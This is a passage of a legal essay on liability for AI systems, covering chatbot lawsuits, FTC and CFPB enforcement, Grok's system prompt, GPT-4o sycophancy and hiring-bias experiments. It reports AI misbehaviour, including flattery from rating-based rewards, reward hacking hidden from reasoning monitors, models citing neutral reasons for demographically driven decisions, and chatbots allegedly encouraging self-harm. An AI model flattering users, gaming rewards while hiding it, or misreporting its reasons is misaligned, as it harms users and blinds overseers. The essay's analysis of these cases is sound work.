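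Moffatt's claim was for negligent misrepresentation, which, unlike deception under the FTC Act, requires a failure to take reasonable care. Rivers found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care. The airline gave no information about how its chatbot worked, so the ruling doesn't establish whether an employee wrote the wrong answer or a model generated it. Sookman (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, considers the decision an incremental step from earlier rulings on pre-programmed tools.

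That difference would matter in a better-argued case. An employee can compare a scripted answer with the company's policy before publishing it. Nobody can read every answer that a language model might give, so reasonable care would have to involve steps like testing a sample of answers, linking the model to the current policy and fixing errors after complaints. An airline with good records of these steps might defeat a negligence claim, but the records wouldn't change whether an answer was misleading under the FTC's deception test.

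| Case | What people wrote or set | What the software estimated | What the authority blamed the company for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivago | Advertisements, ranking formula, minimum payment | Chance of a click | Presenting dearer offers as the best |
| Hello Digit | Guarantee, refund promise | How much a customer could spare | Breaking its promises |
| Rite Aid | Watchlist, confidence threshold, instructions to staff | Whether two faces matched | Failing to test, monitor and train |
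| Air Canada | Fare policy | Unknown | Failing to make sure the chatbot was accurate |

### False claims about AI products

The FTC has recently brought several cases against companies for exaggerating what the AI they sold could do. DoNotPay advertised a "robot lawyer" but, according to the agency, had never tested whether its work matched a human lawyer's. The FTC issued its final order against the company in January 2025. In April 2025 it announced a settlement with Workado, which advertised 98% accuracy for its tool for detecting AI-written text. The FTC alleged that the tool's model had been trained or adjusted for academic writing and was right only 53% of the time on general text.

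In December 2024, the face recognition vendor IntelliVision settled FTC allegations that it couldn't support its claim that its software was free of racial and gender bias. A vendor that makes such a promise needs evidence for it, though one that says nothing about bias may face no deception claim over a learned disparity. Suits that states brought in 2026 over harm from chatbots also rest partly on what companies told users about safety.

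### The Rytr reversal and the makers of tools

A toolmaker is harder to sue when its customers are the ones deceiving people. Rytr sold an AI writing assistant whose features included generating customer reviews. In 2024 the FTC alleged that the service gave customers the means to deceive people, and Rytr accepted an order banning it from offering a review generator. The FTC revoked the order on 22 December 2025. According to Inside Privacy's *FTC Sets Aside Rytr Final Order*, this was the FTC's first step under a White House plan to have the agency reconsider orders that unduly burden AI innovation.

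The FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* describes three situations in which a supplier can be liable for giving others the means to deceive:

1. It supplies deceptive marketing material that sellers then use on consumers.
2. It supplies a product that is inherently deceptive.
3. It knows, or has reason to know, that a customer will use the product to break the law.

The agency concluded that its own complaint fitted none of them. Rytr hadn't written any deceptive marketing, and people could use the tool honestly, for example to draft a review and then edit it. Some users had generated hundreds or thousands of reviews, but the complaint didn't allege that Rytr knew these were deceptive, or even that anyone had published them. The unfairness claim failed because the agency hadn't shown a likely injury or properly weighed the tool's benefits. The order repeats an argument from a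 2024 dissent by Andrew Ferguson, now the FTC's chairman, that the original theory would also condemn makers of pencils and printers.

The comparison with pencils is a little generous to Rytr, whose tool writes detailed accounts of products its users may never have tried. But the FTC did lack evidence. Thousands of reviews from one account are suspicious, and if the FTC had traced some of them to a shopping site, it might have been able to show that Rytr had "reason to know."

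The reversal has limited authority as a precedent because two commissioners decided it, Rytr agreed, and nobody argued the other side. It also leaves vendors liable for false claims about their own products, and the order cites DoNotPay as an example of proper enforcement. The reversal mainly affects vendors whose tools have both honest and dishonest uses. Their knowledge matters again, although they can't necessarily avoid liability by ignoring clear warning signs.

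### Reasons for refusing credit

A US lender that refuses credit must also give specific and accurate reasons. An applicant who gets a false or vague explanation doesn't have to prove that the lender discriminated or meant to mislead. Earnest, for example, allegedly gave wrong reasons because its staff chose them from an incomplete menu.

With a hard-coded rule, the reason is the rule itself: "You went bankrupt in the past seven years." A score adds many things together, so the lender has to work out which of them counted most against the applicant. The official commentary on Regulation B accepts several methods. One compares the applicant with all applicants, and another compares her with those who only just passed. These invented figures show that the methods can disagree:

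| Points for | Applicant | Average of all applicants | Average of those who only just passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low debts | 20 | 35 | 30 |
| Years at current address | 10 | 18 | 24 |

Compared with all applicants, she is 15 points behind on debts and 8 on address, so debt is the main reason. Compared with those who only just passed, she is 10 points behind on debts and 14 on address, so address is the main reason. Both answers are accurate, but they would lead her to do different things before applying again.

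A more complex model may not give each input a fixed number of points. Suppose it rejects people only if they have both a short credit history and several recent applications for credit cards. Changing either fact would reverse the decision. A common technique, the Shapley value, averages each input's effect over every order in which the inputs could be added. Here it would assign half of the refusal to each fact. This equal split is a reasonable convention, but it doesn't reveal a single true cause. With hundreds of overlapping inputs, different methods can produce different lists of reasons for the same refusal.

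The CFPB issued a circular in 2022 saying that lenders must give specific reasons even when they use complex algorithms. The CFPB (2023) added in a second circular that lenders using AI can't rely on the agency's sample checklist if the reasons on it aren't accurate or specific. A lender that reduced someone's credit limit because of what she bought would probably have to say more than "purchasing history".

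Industry lawyers objected in Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *CFPB Calls for Increased Specificity and Accuracy on Reasons for Credit Denials* (2023) that the second circular had "nothing to do with AI", since it would apply to any lender using unusual data. That is largely true, but hardly a reason to treat AI more leniently. Their stronger complaint was that the circular seemed to demand far more detail than the CFPB's own form, which contains broad reasons such as "unable to verify income".

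The circulars' current status is less certain than the duty they explain. In May 2025 the CFPB withdrew 67 guidance documents while continuing to review them, according to the SBA Office of Advocacy's *CFPB Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions* (2025). National Mortgage Professional's *CFPB Issues AI Underwriting Guidance On Adverse Action Notices* reports that the agency restated the duty for machine-learning models in Circular 2026-03, issued on 5 May 2026. The magazine may have misdated Circular 2022-03, which has a very similar number and content.

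The statute and the regulation both still require specific reasons for a denial, because withdrawing a circular repeals neither. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* doesn't list denial notices among this year's changes. A lender that can't tell why its model refused an applicant still has to find out, or use a model it can explain.

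## Language models: written instructions, training and behaviour nobody wrote

The tribunal that ruled against Air Canada never learned whether an employee had written the chatbot's wrong answer or a model had generated it. That distinction is harder to draw with large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, because people write pages of instructions for them but don't write the answers. The model generates text piece by piece, and the weights it acquired in training determine which piece is likely to come next. An instruction changes those odds but doesn't guarantee a result, whereas iTutorGroup's alleged age rule would have rejected the same applicant every time.

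### Five layers of control

| Layer | Who controls it | What it does | Record it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specification | Developer | Describes how the model should behave | A dated document, sometimes public |
| System prompt | Developer or deployer | Gives the model instructions before the user's first message | Exact wording, if someone keeps old versions |
| Deployer's settings | Company using the model | Add documents and fix the form of the answer | Configuration files, usually private |
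| Training target | Developer | Determines which answers training makes more likely | Scoring rules, test results and launch decisions, usually private |
| Emergent behaviour | Nobody directly | Adds patterns that no one wrote or requested | Only the outputs, until someone tests for the pattern |

OpenAI's specification, the Model Spec, affects ChatGPT mainly through training and testing, so the company can write a sensible rule and still release a model that breaks it. A system prompt works much faster. Changing it can alter a model's behaviour without a full update, as Lucas Hansen of the non-profit CivAI told Fortune (2025).

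An employer that builds a hiring tool on another company's model usually writes its own system prompt. It also decides what information about the job to give the model, and whether the model should generate an explanation before its answer. These settings are configuration, like the look-back periods in CrimSAFE, but a sentence in a prompt doesn't have the certain effect that a look-back period does.

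The written layers can provide very direct evidence. In August 2025, 44 state attorneys general wrote to 12 AI companies about chatbots and children. Internal Meta documents had authorised its assistants to "flirt and engage in romantic roleplay with children", according to the Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Demands Companies End Predatory AI Interactions with Kids* (2025). Meta said the examples were errors and that it had removed them. If the attorneys general described the documents correctly, a plaintiff could build a case on them without examining the model.

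### Grok's old instructions

In July 2025 Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, posted antisemitic comments and invoked Hitler. xAI blamed the system prompt. According to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*, a code update late on 7 July had accidentally restored deprecated instructions, which stayed live for 16 hours.

xAI said it had found the lines responsible through "ablations", which means removing parts of the prompt and checking whether the behaviour changes. Willison (2025) quotes the three lines. One described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". The others told it to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and to reply like a human and keep things engaging.

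None of the lines mentions Jews or Hitler. Someone reading them in advance might have expected rudeness but could hardly have predicted the posts. An ablation can show that the posts would not have appeared without a particular line, but not that the line was the only cause. Czopek (2025) concludes in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* that Grok's training and the material it draws on probably contributed too. Musk said the bot had been "too compliant to user prompts".

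The published prompt was also an incomplete record. Fortune reported that xAI had changed it on the same Monday, telling Grok to assume that viewpoints from the media are biased and not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims if it could substantiate them. xAI instead blamed older lines that the code had inserted. If xAI is right, an outsider who studied only the new wording would have blamed the wrong text. The company's account can be checked, because software companies normally keep a history of who changed which line and when.

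Grok 4, a newer version, soon showed a habit of searching for Musk's opinions before answering some political questions. According to The Decoder, its system prompt contained no instruction to do so and told it to consult sources representing all sides. Willison thinks the most likely explanation is that the model had information that xAI built it and that Musk owns xAI. A plaintiff who read every version of the prompt would find no line responsible for the behaviour.

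### Flattery from a rating button

In late April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a widely used model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains the causes in unusual detail.

OpenAI first trains a model on examples of good answers. The model then writes answers of its own, which OpenAI scores with several reward signals. OpenAI adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. The signals measure, among other things, whether an answer is correct and follows the Model Spec, and whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT.

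Some invented numbers show how that could produce flattery. Suppose

score = main signal + k × user rating

where k is the weight that the developer gives to ratings. A candid answer about a weak business plan gets 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 from users. A flattering answer gets 0.6 and 0.9. If k is 0.4, the candid answer wins by 1.00 to 0.96. If k is 0.6, the flattering one wins by 1.14 to 1.10, and training starts to favour flattery. Nobody has asked for it. Someone has only decided that users' opinions should count for a little more.

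OpenAI gave a similar but more tentative explanation. Its early assessment was that several changes that had each looked beneficial had together weakened the main reward signal limiting flattery. The Model Spec explicitly discouraged flattery throughout.

Before OpenAI launched the GPT-4o update, its automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version liked it. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. The company had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o "for a while" but had no launch test for it. It released the update anyway and later described this as "the wrong call". The rollout finished on a Friday. On Sunday night OpenAI edited the system prompt as a quick fix, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version.

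Nobody programmed the flattery, but people at OpenAI had chosen the training signal, had not written a test for it and had overruled the testers. The fault began with a decision about what to measure, as it did with the health-care program that predicted costs instead of illness.

### Telling a model not to discriminate

An employer worried about bias might add a sentence to the system prompt that forbids it. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, tested whether this works. They changed the names on 111 real résumés from the information technology sector, so that versions of the same résumé suggested a Black or a white candidate, or a man or a woman. Several language models then decided whom to interview. Each prompt included one of four warnings against bias, ranging from a short reminder of the law to a detailed explanation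 of fair hiring.

When the prompt contained little else, the warnings appeared to work. Interview rates for Black and white candidates differed by about two percentage points at most. The researchers then added text that a real employer might supply: the company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. With Meta's description, racial gaps of six to nine points appeared in GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash. In Mistral Small, an open model, the gap rose from two points to 11.

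The gap disappeared when the researchers asked the three commercial models to reason before answering, but it returned when they also told the models to accept only the top 10% of candidates. None of the added text mentioned candidates' race or sex. The gaps always favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men, and they persisted after the researchers deleted the passages about diversity from Meta's description.

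The largest average gaps were about 12 percentage points. Whether a gap of that size would break the four-fifths rule depends on how selective the employer is. Interview rates of 90% and 78% give an impact ratio of 0.87, which passes, but rates of 30% and 18% give 0.60, which fails. The law protects white and male applicants too, so an employer couldn't defend the gap on the grounds that they were the ones disadvantaged.

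Karvonen and Marks cite a large 2025 study by An, Huang and colleagues that included job descriptions and locations and found smaller gaps, of one or two points. Karvonen and Marks's own prompts mostly lacked job descriptions, which real screening would include, and developers have since released newer models. The exact figures in their study may therefore not apply to any product on sale today. But the effect of a warning depended so heavily on the surrounding text that an employer would have to test its full prompt, and test it again after each change.

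Removing names doesn't solve the problem either. The researchers added a line about membership in a college's alumni network to anonymous résumés. The open models favoured graduates of Howard and Morehouse, which are historically Black, over those of Georgetown and Emory. This supports the first step of Derek Mobley's argument against Workday, that software can infer race from a college such as Morehouse. However, the experiment didn't involve Workday's tools, and the inference here would have helped him.

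Karvonen and Marks had more success when they changed the model's internal calculations. A language model turns text into long lists of numbers called activations. The researchers averaged these for texts about Black people and texts about white people, and treated the difference between the averages as a direction that represents race. They then moved every résumé to the midpoint along that direction:

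v′ = v − (v·u − b)u

Here v is the original activation, u is the direction scaled to length one, and b is the midpoint. If résumés with Black-associated names average 3 along this direction and those with white-associated names average 1, the correction puts every résumé at 2. They did the same for gender. The gaps fell below 2.5 points in every scenario and usually below one, while scores on a general knowledge test dropped by 0.1 to 3.7 points.

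The correction resembles Pope and Sydnor's method for credit models and probably raises the same unsettled question about disparate treatment. It also requires access to the model's internals. An employer that rents a commercial model over the internet generally lacks that access and must rely on instructions and tests.

### Reasons that leave out the trait

Karvonen and Marks used keywords and a second language model to search the models' explanations of their hiring decisions for any mention of race or gender. They found none, even where interview rates clearly differed between groups. They also examined 63 résumés on which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision flipped when only the demographic signal changed. The model gave neutral-sounding reasons every time.

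A language model's explanation that mentions no discriminatory reason is therefore very weak evidence that no such reason affected the decision. A plaintiff can learn more by submitting two matched applications, as the rejected tutor in effect did to iTutorGroup. A lender would also be unwise to copy its reasons for refusing credit from the model's explanation.

A mistake in training can make explanations even less reliable. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report published in October, describes a small training run that was not part of any product. A penalty for reward hacking, which means earning a high score through a shortcut instead of doing the task, was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Cheng (2026) quotes the results in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. Words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of hacking in the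 solutions rose by 26%. The share of hacks not mentioned in the reasoning rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end.

Suppose the model hacked 100 tasks at the start and 126 at the end. A reviewer who counted only the hacks mentioned in the reasoning would have seen the count fall from about 89 to 80, and might have concluded that the penalty was working. In a comparable run without access to the reasoning, such mentions stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the change.

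The run did not involve discrimination, but a developer could easily make the same mistake with a hiring model. Penalising the model for mentioning race in its reasoning might make it mention race less without making it treat applicants more equally. The developer would then have damaged evidence it might later need, even though nobody intended to hide anything.

### Two families' claims

The main lawsuits over chatbots concern harm to users, not discrimination. Since nobody wrote the harmful messages, the plaintiffs have had to base their claims on decisions that people made earlier.

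Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies in federal court in Florida in October 2024, after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide. He had spent months talking to chatbots on the company's app, where users describe characters and a language model plays them. Garcia's claims were mainly about the app's design and release. She alleged that the company had made the characters seem human and offered them to children without proper age checks or warnings.

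The company argued that the app was not a product and that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's words as speech. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the case continue. She treated the app as a product for claims about its design, such as the missing age checks, but not for claims about the ideas expressed in conversations. She also declined to hold, at that stage, that the output was speech. The ruling is important for what a plaintiff may argue, but the parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so there was no finding about what caused Sewell's death.

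Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in California in August 2025 over the death of their 16-year-old son, Adam. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026), filed in a later case, quotes their allegations that ChatGPT helped Adam plan his suicide and discouraged him from leaving a sign that might have led someone to stop him.

Two months later the Raines added a claim about a written choice. They alleged that before releasing GPT-4o, OpenAI changed its guidelines to keep ChatGPT in conversations about self-harm, which it had previously been told to refuse. They also alleged that OpenAI cut safety testing short to launch ahead of Google, a claim about release and inadequate testing.

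Dated versions of the guidelines should show whether OpenAI made the change, but not whether the change caused the messages, because the Model Spec of May 2024 also barred ChatGPT from encouraging self-harm. If the allegations about the conversations are true, ChatGPT's messages violated that rule, and the Raines need evidence about training and testing to explain why. OpenAI denied responsibility in November 2025. It said that ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had broken OpenAI's terms by using the service without a parent's consent and by getting around its safeguards.

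### The states and the FTC

On 1 June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. It also named the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, as a defendant. The state alleges deceptive and unfair practices, negligence, product liability and public nuisance, according to ArcaMax and EPIC.

Florida's complaint draws on nearly every layer. The written choices it cites include a memory feature that was on by default and let ChatGPT tailor answers to what a user had said before. On training, it alleges that OpenAI engineered ChatGPT to agree with people because longer conversations produce more data and more paid subscriptions. On release, it alleges that Altman personally chose which features went into production and that he and the company ignored safety warnings (Fortune, 2026). It also faults OpenAI for not verifying ages in the free version.

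The deception claim doesn't depend on any of this, because it concerns OpenAI's advertisements, which Florida argues promoted ChatGPT as safe and reliable without disclosing that it can be wrong. A person wrote each advertisement, so a court can compare it with how the product performs, much as the CFPB compared Hello Digit's guarantee with its customers' overdrafts. According to Benzinga, OpenAI told reporters that it was "committed to getting this right", and a separate criminal investigation by the state was still under way.

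On 14 October, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI in their own courts. They allege that the company designed ChatGPT to be overly agreeable and to simulate compassion, and that it misled consumers about the risks, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026). The allegations thus cover both what ChatGPT was trained to do and a failure to disclose its risks. Some of the states also want a court to restrict the development of self-improving AI models unless developers can show that the models are aligned with human values, which goes far beyond the usual remedy for a misleading claim.

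OpenAI replied that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections", including parental controls and break reminders, and that no system can be perfect. It wants rules for the whole industry, "not just one company", as *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) reports. In both sets of state suits, the states' claims about OpenAI's design and knowledge are still allegations.

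Investigators can ask about the private layers before they accuse anyone. The FTC opened an inquiry into chatbots' effects on children in September 2025, as Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* notes. The agency ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Character Technologies and Meta, to explain how they test their chatbots, approve characters and make money from engagement. The orders also covered training targets and release decisions, but they alleged no violation.

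### Whether anyone designed the flattery

Florida describes sycophancy as a "design feature", while OpenAI describes the flattery of April 2025 as an unintended result of training. Much of the states' case depends on how a court treats that difference.

If "designed" means that someone wrote an instruction to flatter, the Model Spec is evidence against the claim. The states' better argument is that OpenAI chose a training target that rewarded agreement and had reason to expect flattery. According to PPC Land, Florida's complaint relies on OpenAI's own statements about GPT-4o and cites an analysis of 47,000 conversations in which ChatGPT told users "yes" about ten times as often as "no". That ratio proves little by itself, because people may ask more questions whose correct answer is yes.

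Adam Raine died on 11 April 2025, and the shooting at Florida State University that Florida also links to ChatGPT took place on 17 April. OpenAI began releasing the April update a week after the shooting, so the update can't have contributed to either event. The plaintiffs need evidence about earlier versions. OpenAI's admission that it had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time may be more useful to them than the update.

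The new reward signal also came from users' ratings, not from how long they kept talking. It therefore supports the claim that OpenAI rewarded popular answers, but not the claim that it trained ChatGPT to prolong conversations for profit. OpenAI has said that it looks at "usage patterns" when it tests a new version on a small group of users, but it hasn't said how much those patterns count towards a decision to launch.

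The answer may be in records that a coalition of 42 attorneys general demanded on 12 June 2026. *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing* (Harvey, 2026) reports that their subpoena covers sycophancy and how OpenAI keeps users engaged. OpenAI told Bloomberg Law that it was cooperating (*OpenAI Probed by Coalition of State Attorneys General*, 2026). The weights OpenAI gave to its reward signals, and the figures its managers saw before each launch, would show much more about design than the conversations can.

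## Whose knowledge and purpose count when software acts

The attorneys general investigating OpenAI want to know what its managers saw and decided before each launch. Courts faced a similar problem long before chatbots, when a company's computer did something that had legal consequences only if someone had known about it or intended it. One such case concerned car insurance, and another concerned cryptocurrency trading.

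### A lapsed policy that a computer renewed

Alfred Bockhorst's car insurance with State Farm lapsed in August 1969 because he hadn't paid the premium. At about 12:45 a.m. on 4 October, he was in an accident that killed a pedestrian. Later that morning he posted a cheque for six months' cover and told State Farm's local agent what had happened. The agent forwarded the cheque to the regional office without mentioning the accident or when he had received the payment. By Monday the claims staff knew about the accident and doubted that Bockhorst was covered, but nobody had entered this into the computer that processed the cheque. The computer issued a notice renewing the policy from 12:01 a.m. on 4 October, shortly before the accident.

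Under Kansas law, an insurer waives its right to refuse cover only if it knows the facts and gives up the right intentionally. In *State Farm Mutual Automobile Insurance Company v. Bockhorst* (1972), State Farm argued that it had done nothing intentionally because a computer had renewed the policy automatically. The Tenth Circuit, a federal appeals court, rejected this argument. It attributed the claims staff's knowledge to the whole company and treated the renewal notice as the company's deliberate act. The court reasoned that a computer follows the information and directions people give it, so people are at fault if it "does not think like a man."

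In *Bockhorst*, no single employee had both known about the accident and decided to renew the policy. The court found an intentional waiver by combining one department's knowledge with another department's computer output. The same reasoning could help a plaintiff suing a lender whose compliance office has an audit of its postcode model that the underwriters have never seen. The lender would struggle to deny knowing what the audit found. But *Feeney* requires purpose, and a court can't find that a lender meant to exclude people by combining two departments that both lacked that aim. *Bockhorst* also doesn't combine knowledge across companies, which a plaintiff would need in Judge Lin's hypothetical about a vendor's hidden college filter.

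### Thirteen trades at 250 times the market price

Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange in Singapore. Its own software did about 98% of the market-making there, constantly offering to buy and sell so that other traders had someone to deal with. B2C2, an English trading company, traded on the exchange using software that its director, Maxime Boonen, had designed. B2C2's software calculated its prices from the 20 best orders on the exchange. In case there were too few orders, Boonen gave it a fallback price of 10 bitcoin for one ether, another cryptocurrency. The market price was about 0.04 bitcoin.

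On 13 April 2017 Quoine changed some passwords and forgot to update its market-making program, which lost access to outside prices and stopped placing new orders. The existing orders dwindled. Six days later, the exchange calculated from the few that remained that two customers might be unable to repay ether they had borrowed, and automatically bought ether on their behalf at the best available price, which by then was B2C2's fallback price. In 13 trades, B2C2 sold about 309 ether for about 3,093 bitcoin. At the market price, it would have received about 12 bitcoin.

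Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued for breach of contract. Quoine's main defence was that the buyers had made a mistake. In Singapore a contract is void if one side is mistaken about a basic term and the other side knows it. A court can also set a contract aside if the other side ought to have known and behaved unconscionably. But nobody at B2C2 knew about the trades until they were over.

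In *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), the Singapore Court of Appeal upheld B2C2's contract claim by four to one. The majority looked to Boonen's state of mind because his program was deterministic, meaning it always gave the same output for the same input and couldn't develop responses of its own. They asked whether he had written it knowing, or with reason to know, that only a mistaken trader would accept such an offer, and whether he meant to take advantage of that. The trial judge had found that he didn't. Boonen had twice lowered the fallback price, mainly wanted to keep the software running and protect his company, and saw no real possibility that anyone would accept the price. To have known of the mistake, he would have had to foresee "a perfect storm of events".

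The trial judge had considered only what Boonen knew when he wrote the code. The appeal judges extended the period up to the moment of the contract and included the knowledge of whoever was running the program. Otherwise someone could discover a mistake later and leave the software on to profit from it.

This reasoning about knowledge was partly a fallback, because the majority had already held that the buyers were mistaken about how the exchange would work, not about a term of the contract. That holding was probably enough to defeat the main version of the defence.

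### The dissent, and systems that learn

Jonathan Mance, a former UK Supreme Court judge, thought the majority's test required predicting the future. He agreed that the buyers had made no mistake about a term, but would have set the trades aside under equity, the body of rules that lets judges relieve unfair results. He asked what a reasonable trader who knew the circumstances would have thought. When Boonen saw the trades the next morning, he emailed Quoine about a "Major Quoine database breakdown". Mance wrote that "computers are outworkers, not overlords" and that the parties had not submitted to them unconditionally. The majority considered a hypothetical human check artificial because both sides had chosen to trade without one.

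Mance's test works well for a price 250 times too high. It would be less useful for a learned proxy, because a manager who looked at one refusal from postcode 1 would notice nothing odd. The pattern appears only across many decisions, and even a manager who saw it might think it justified.

The trial judge expected the law to develop further for a computer that could "be said to have a mind of its own". *Non-Deterministic Artificial Intelligence Systems and the Future of the Law* examines whose mental state matters when a non-deterministic system makes a contract with no person involved at the time. But determinism may be the wrong test. The postcode model is deterministic in the ordinary sense, since it scores everyone in postcode 1 at 18% every time, yet no one programmed that score. A court that traced the score back to the developer's state of mind would find only a wish to predict default.

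The longer period in *Quoine* is more useful for trained models because it covers an operator who discovers a proxy after launch. But the majority's example was someone who keeps a program running intending to exploit the mistake. That person is more like an operator who keeps a model because of whom it rejects than one who keeps it for its accuracy.

### Five proposals and four cases

Scholars and legislators have proposed several ways to deal with software that no one fully directs. The table applies five of them to iTutorGroup's alleged age rule, the college default rate in Earnest's scorecard, the postcode model and ChatGPT's flattery in April 2025.

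| Proposal | Hard-coded age rule | Chosen default rate | Learned postcode proxy | Emergent flattery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge people by reasonable care | Adds little, as the rule is explicit | May not apply to a scorecard weighted by hand | Would reasonable testing have found it? | Would a careful developer have tested for it? |
| Define intent by what behaviour aims at | Program has no aim; look at the author | Program has no aim; look at the author | Depends on what counts as the agent | Possibly intended, if it stops once approval is certain |
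| Inspect stored human choices | Code reveals the rule | Records may reveal who chose it and when | Retraining can show which choices allowed it | Reward weights and launch records matter most |
| Penalise known or wilfully ignored harm | Adds little | Did managers know its effect or avoid finding out? | Did managers know its effect or avoid finding out? | Did managers consciously run a serious risk? |
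| EU product liability without fault | No compensable damage | No compensable damage | No compensable damage | Covered if a defect causes a listed kind of harm |

### Reasonable care in place of intent

Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, worry that companies could escape liability by using software that can't intend anything. They would have the law presume that a program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions. Where a law requires purpose, knowledge or recklessness from a human, they would ask whether the people who designed, maintained and used the program acted reasonably.

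One of Ayres and Balkin's examples is a language model that invents a list of crimes for a real person. If that person is a public figure, US law holds a human author liable only if the author knew the claim was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. This test makes no sense for a model, so they would treat the model like a badly designed product. The developer would have to take reasonable care in choosing training material, filtering harmful output, testing, and fixing new problems.

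They argue that the law requires intent mainly to protect human liberty, such as the freedom to speak without fear that an honest mistake will lead to a lawsuit. A program has no liberty to protect and can't be frightened into silence, but its developers can fear lawsuits. A bank might drop a useful credit model because it can't predict what a jury will later call reasonable.

The proposal suits ChatGPT's flattery, since OpenAI had discussed the risk and had no launch test for it. It is harder to apply to discrimination, which Ayres and Balkin don't discuss. Helen Feeney argued for the presumption that people intend foreseeable consequences, and lost. The proposal could also treat similar lenders differently. If Earnest's scorecard doesn't count as AI, a plaintiff alleging disparate treatment would have to prove purpose against Earnest but only carelessness against a lender whose trained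 model relied on the same variable. A court couldn't adopt the proposal under a statute like the Texas AI act, which expressly requires intent to discriminate.

Ayres and Balkin also assume that there is always a person or company to hold responsible. Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026) quotes a paper by Shruti Rajagopalan on AI agents, which act on other computers without someone approving each step. She observes that such agents sometimes have no identifiable human responsible for them. This is hardly a problem with a bank's credit model, but it could be with an agent that someone released anonymously.

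### Intent as the aim of behaviour

Another approach is to define intent so that a system can have it without having a mind. Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, give this as a first version:

an agent that chose action *a* intended outcome *o* if, once another action *a′* is guaranteed to bring about *o* too, *a′* is just as good for the agent

Alice waters her plants in order to make them grow if she would stop once their growth was guaranteed. If Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and also destroys Alice's car, he doesn't intend to destroy the car, because he would still light the fire if the car's destruction were guaranteed.

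Applied to the invented lender, the test gives an interesting result. The postcode model rejects 800 members of B and 200 of A, all from postcode 1. Suppose some other filter had already removed those 800. The remaining 200 have a default risk of 10%, well under the 15% cut-off, so a lender that retrained the model would now approve them. Rejecting people in postcode 1 had been worthwhile only because it excluded members of B. In the debt version, removing the 800 indebted members of B leaves 200 indebted members of A with a risk of 18%, and the retrained model would still reject them. Excluding B was therefore the whole point of using postcode, but not of using debt. (A refined definition allows for several reasons at once. Under it, the debt model would intend to reject indebted people from both groups.)

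This matches what an auditor finds by adding group data and retraining. But the finished postcode model has fixed weights and wouldn't react to the filter. Only the lender's process of retraining and applying a cut-off would react, so that process would have to count as the agent. *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* (Ashton, 2021) sets conditions for intent that exclude a simple credit model. A system must be able to predict the results of its actions with its own causal model, and must have plans and aims.

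The idea is a better fit for systems that pursue goals. Ward and colleagues discuss a program that learned to play a video game in which the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When researchers put the coin directly in front of it, the program still ran to the end. It had learned to reach the end, a perfect proxy for the coin during training, so getting the coin was not a sufficient reason for its behaviour. Investigators could test a chatbot's flattery similarly, by telling the model that the user has already given the answer a thumbs-up. If the flattery stops, that is some evidence that the model was seeking approval.

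The test gives only some evidence of intent, because changing a prompt can change more than one thing. Ward and colleagues asked GPT-4 to translate French instructions for making an explosive, and it did. When the prompt also named the explosive and said the user already knew how to make it, GPT-4 refused. Applied mechanically, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user. More likely, naming the explosive made the model recognise the danger or give more weight to avoiding harm.

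In *The Phantom Agent*, Gervais and Nay (2026) prefer a list of factors to a definition of intent. Courts would consider how independently a system acts, whether it persists when it meets obstacles, whether its design encourages people to rely on it, how opaque it is, and how risky its setting is. A system might then count as acting intentionally in a claim for compensation but not in a criminal case. If a company can't explain a system it controls, a court could draw conclusions against the company, which would help someone rejected by a learned proxy. But opacity and risk are reasons to make the plaintiff's case easier, not evidence that the system was aiming at anything, so it would be more candid to change the burden of proof than to call the result intent.

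Under all these definitions, an algorithm's intent is separate from its owner's. Ashton suggests that the algorithm's intent might be useful evidence of its owner's state of mind, but not proof. This evidence would be weak for a lender that never examined how its model worked.

### Stored records of human choices

*Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2019) emphasizes proof. It describes the challenge of regulating discrimination as "fundamentally one of attribution" and identifies the people who build algorithms as their weak point. Those people choose the outcome to predict, the candidate inputs and the training sample.

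A company can store all three, which it can't do with a recruiter's private thoughts. An investigator could then change any of them and retrain the model, much as an auditor does when removing an input. Records might also show that someone added a variable the day after a meeting about the racial makeup of the company's customers.

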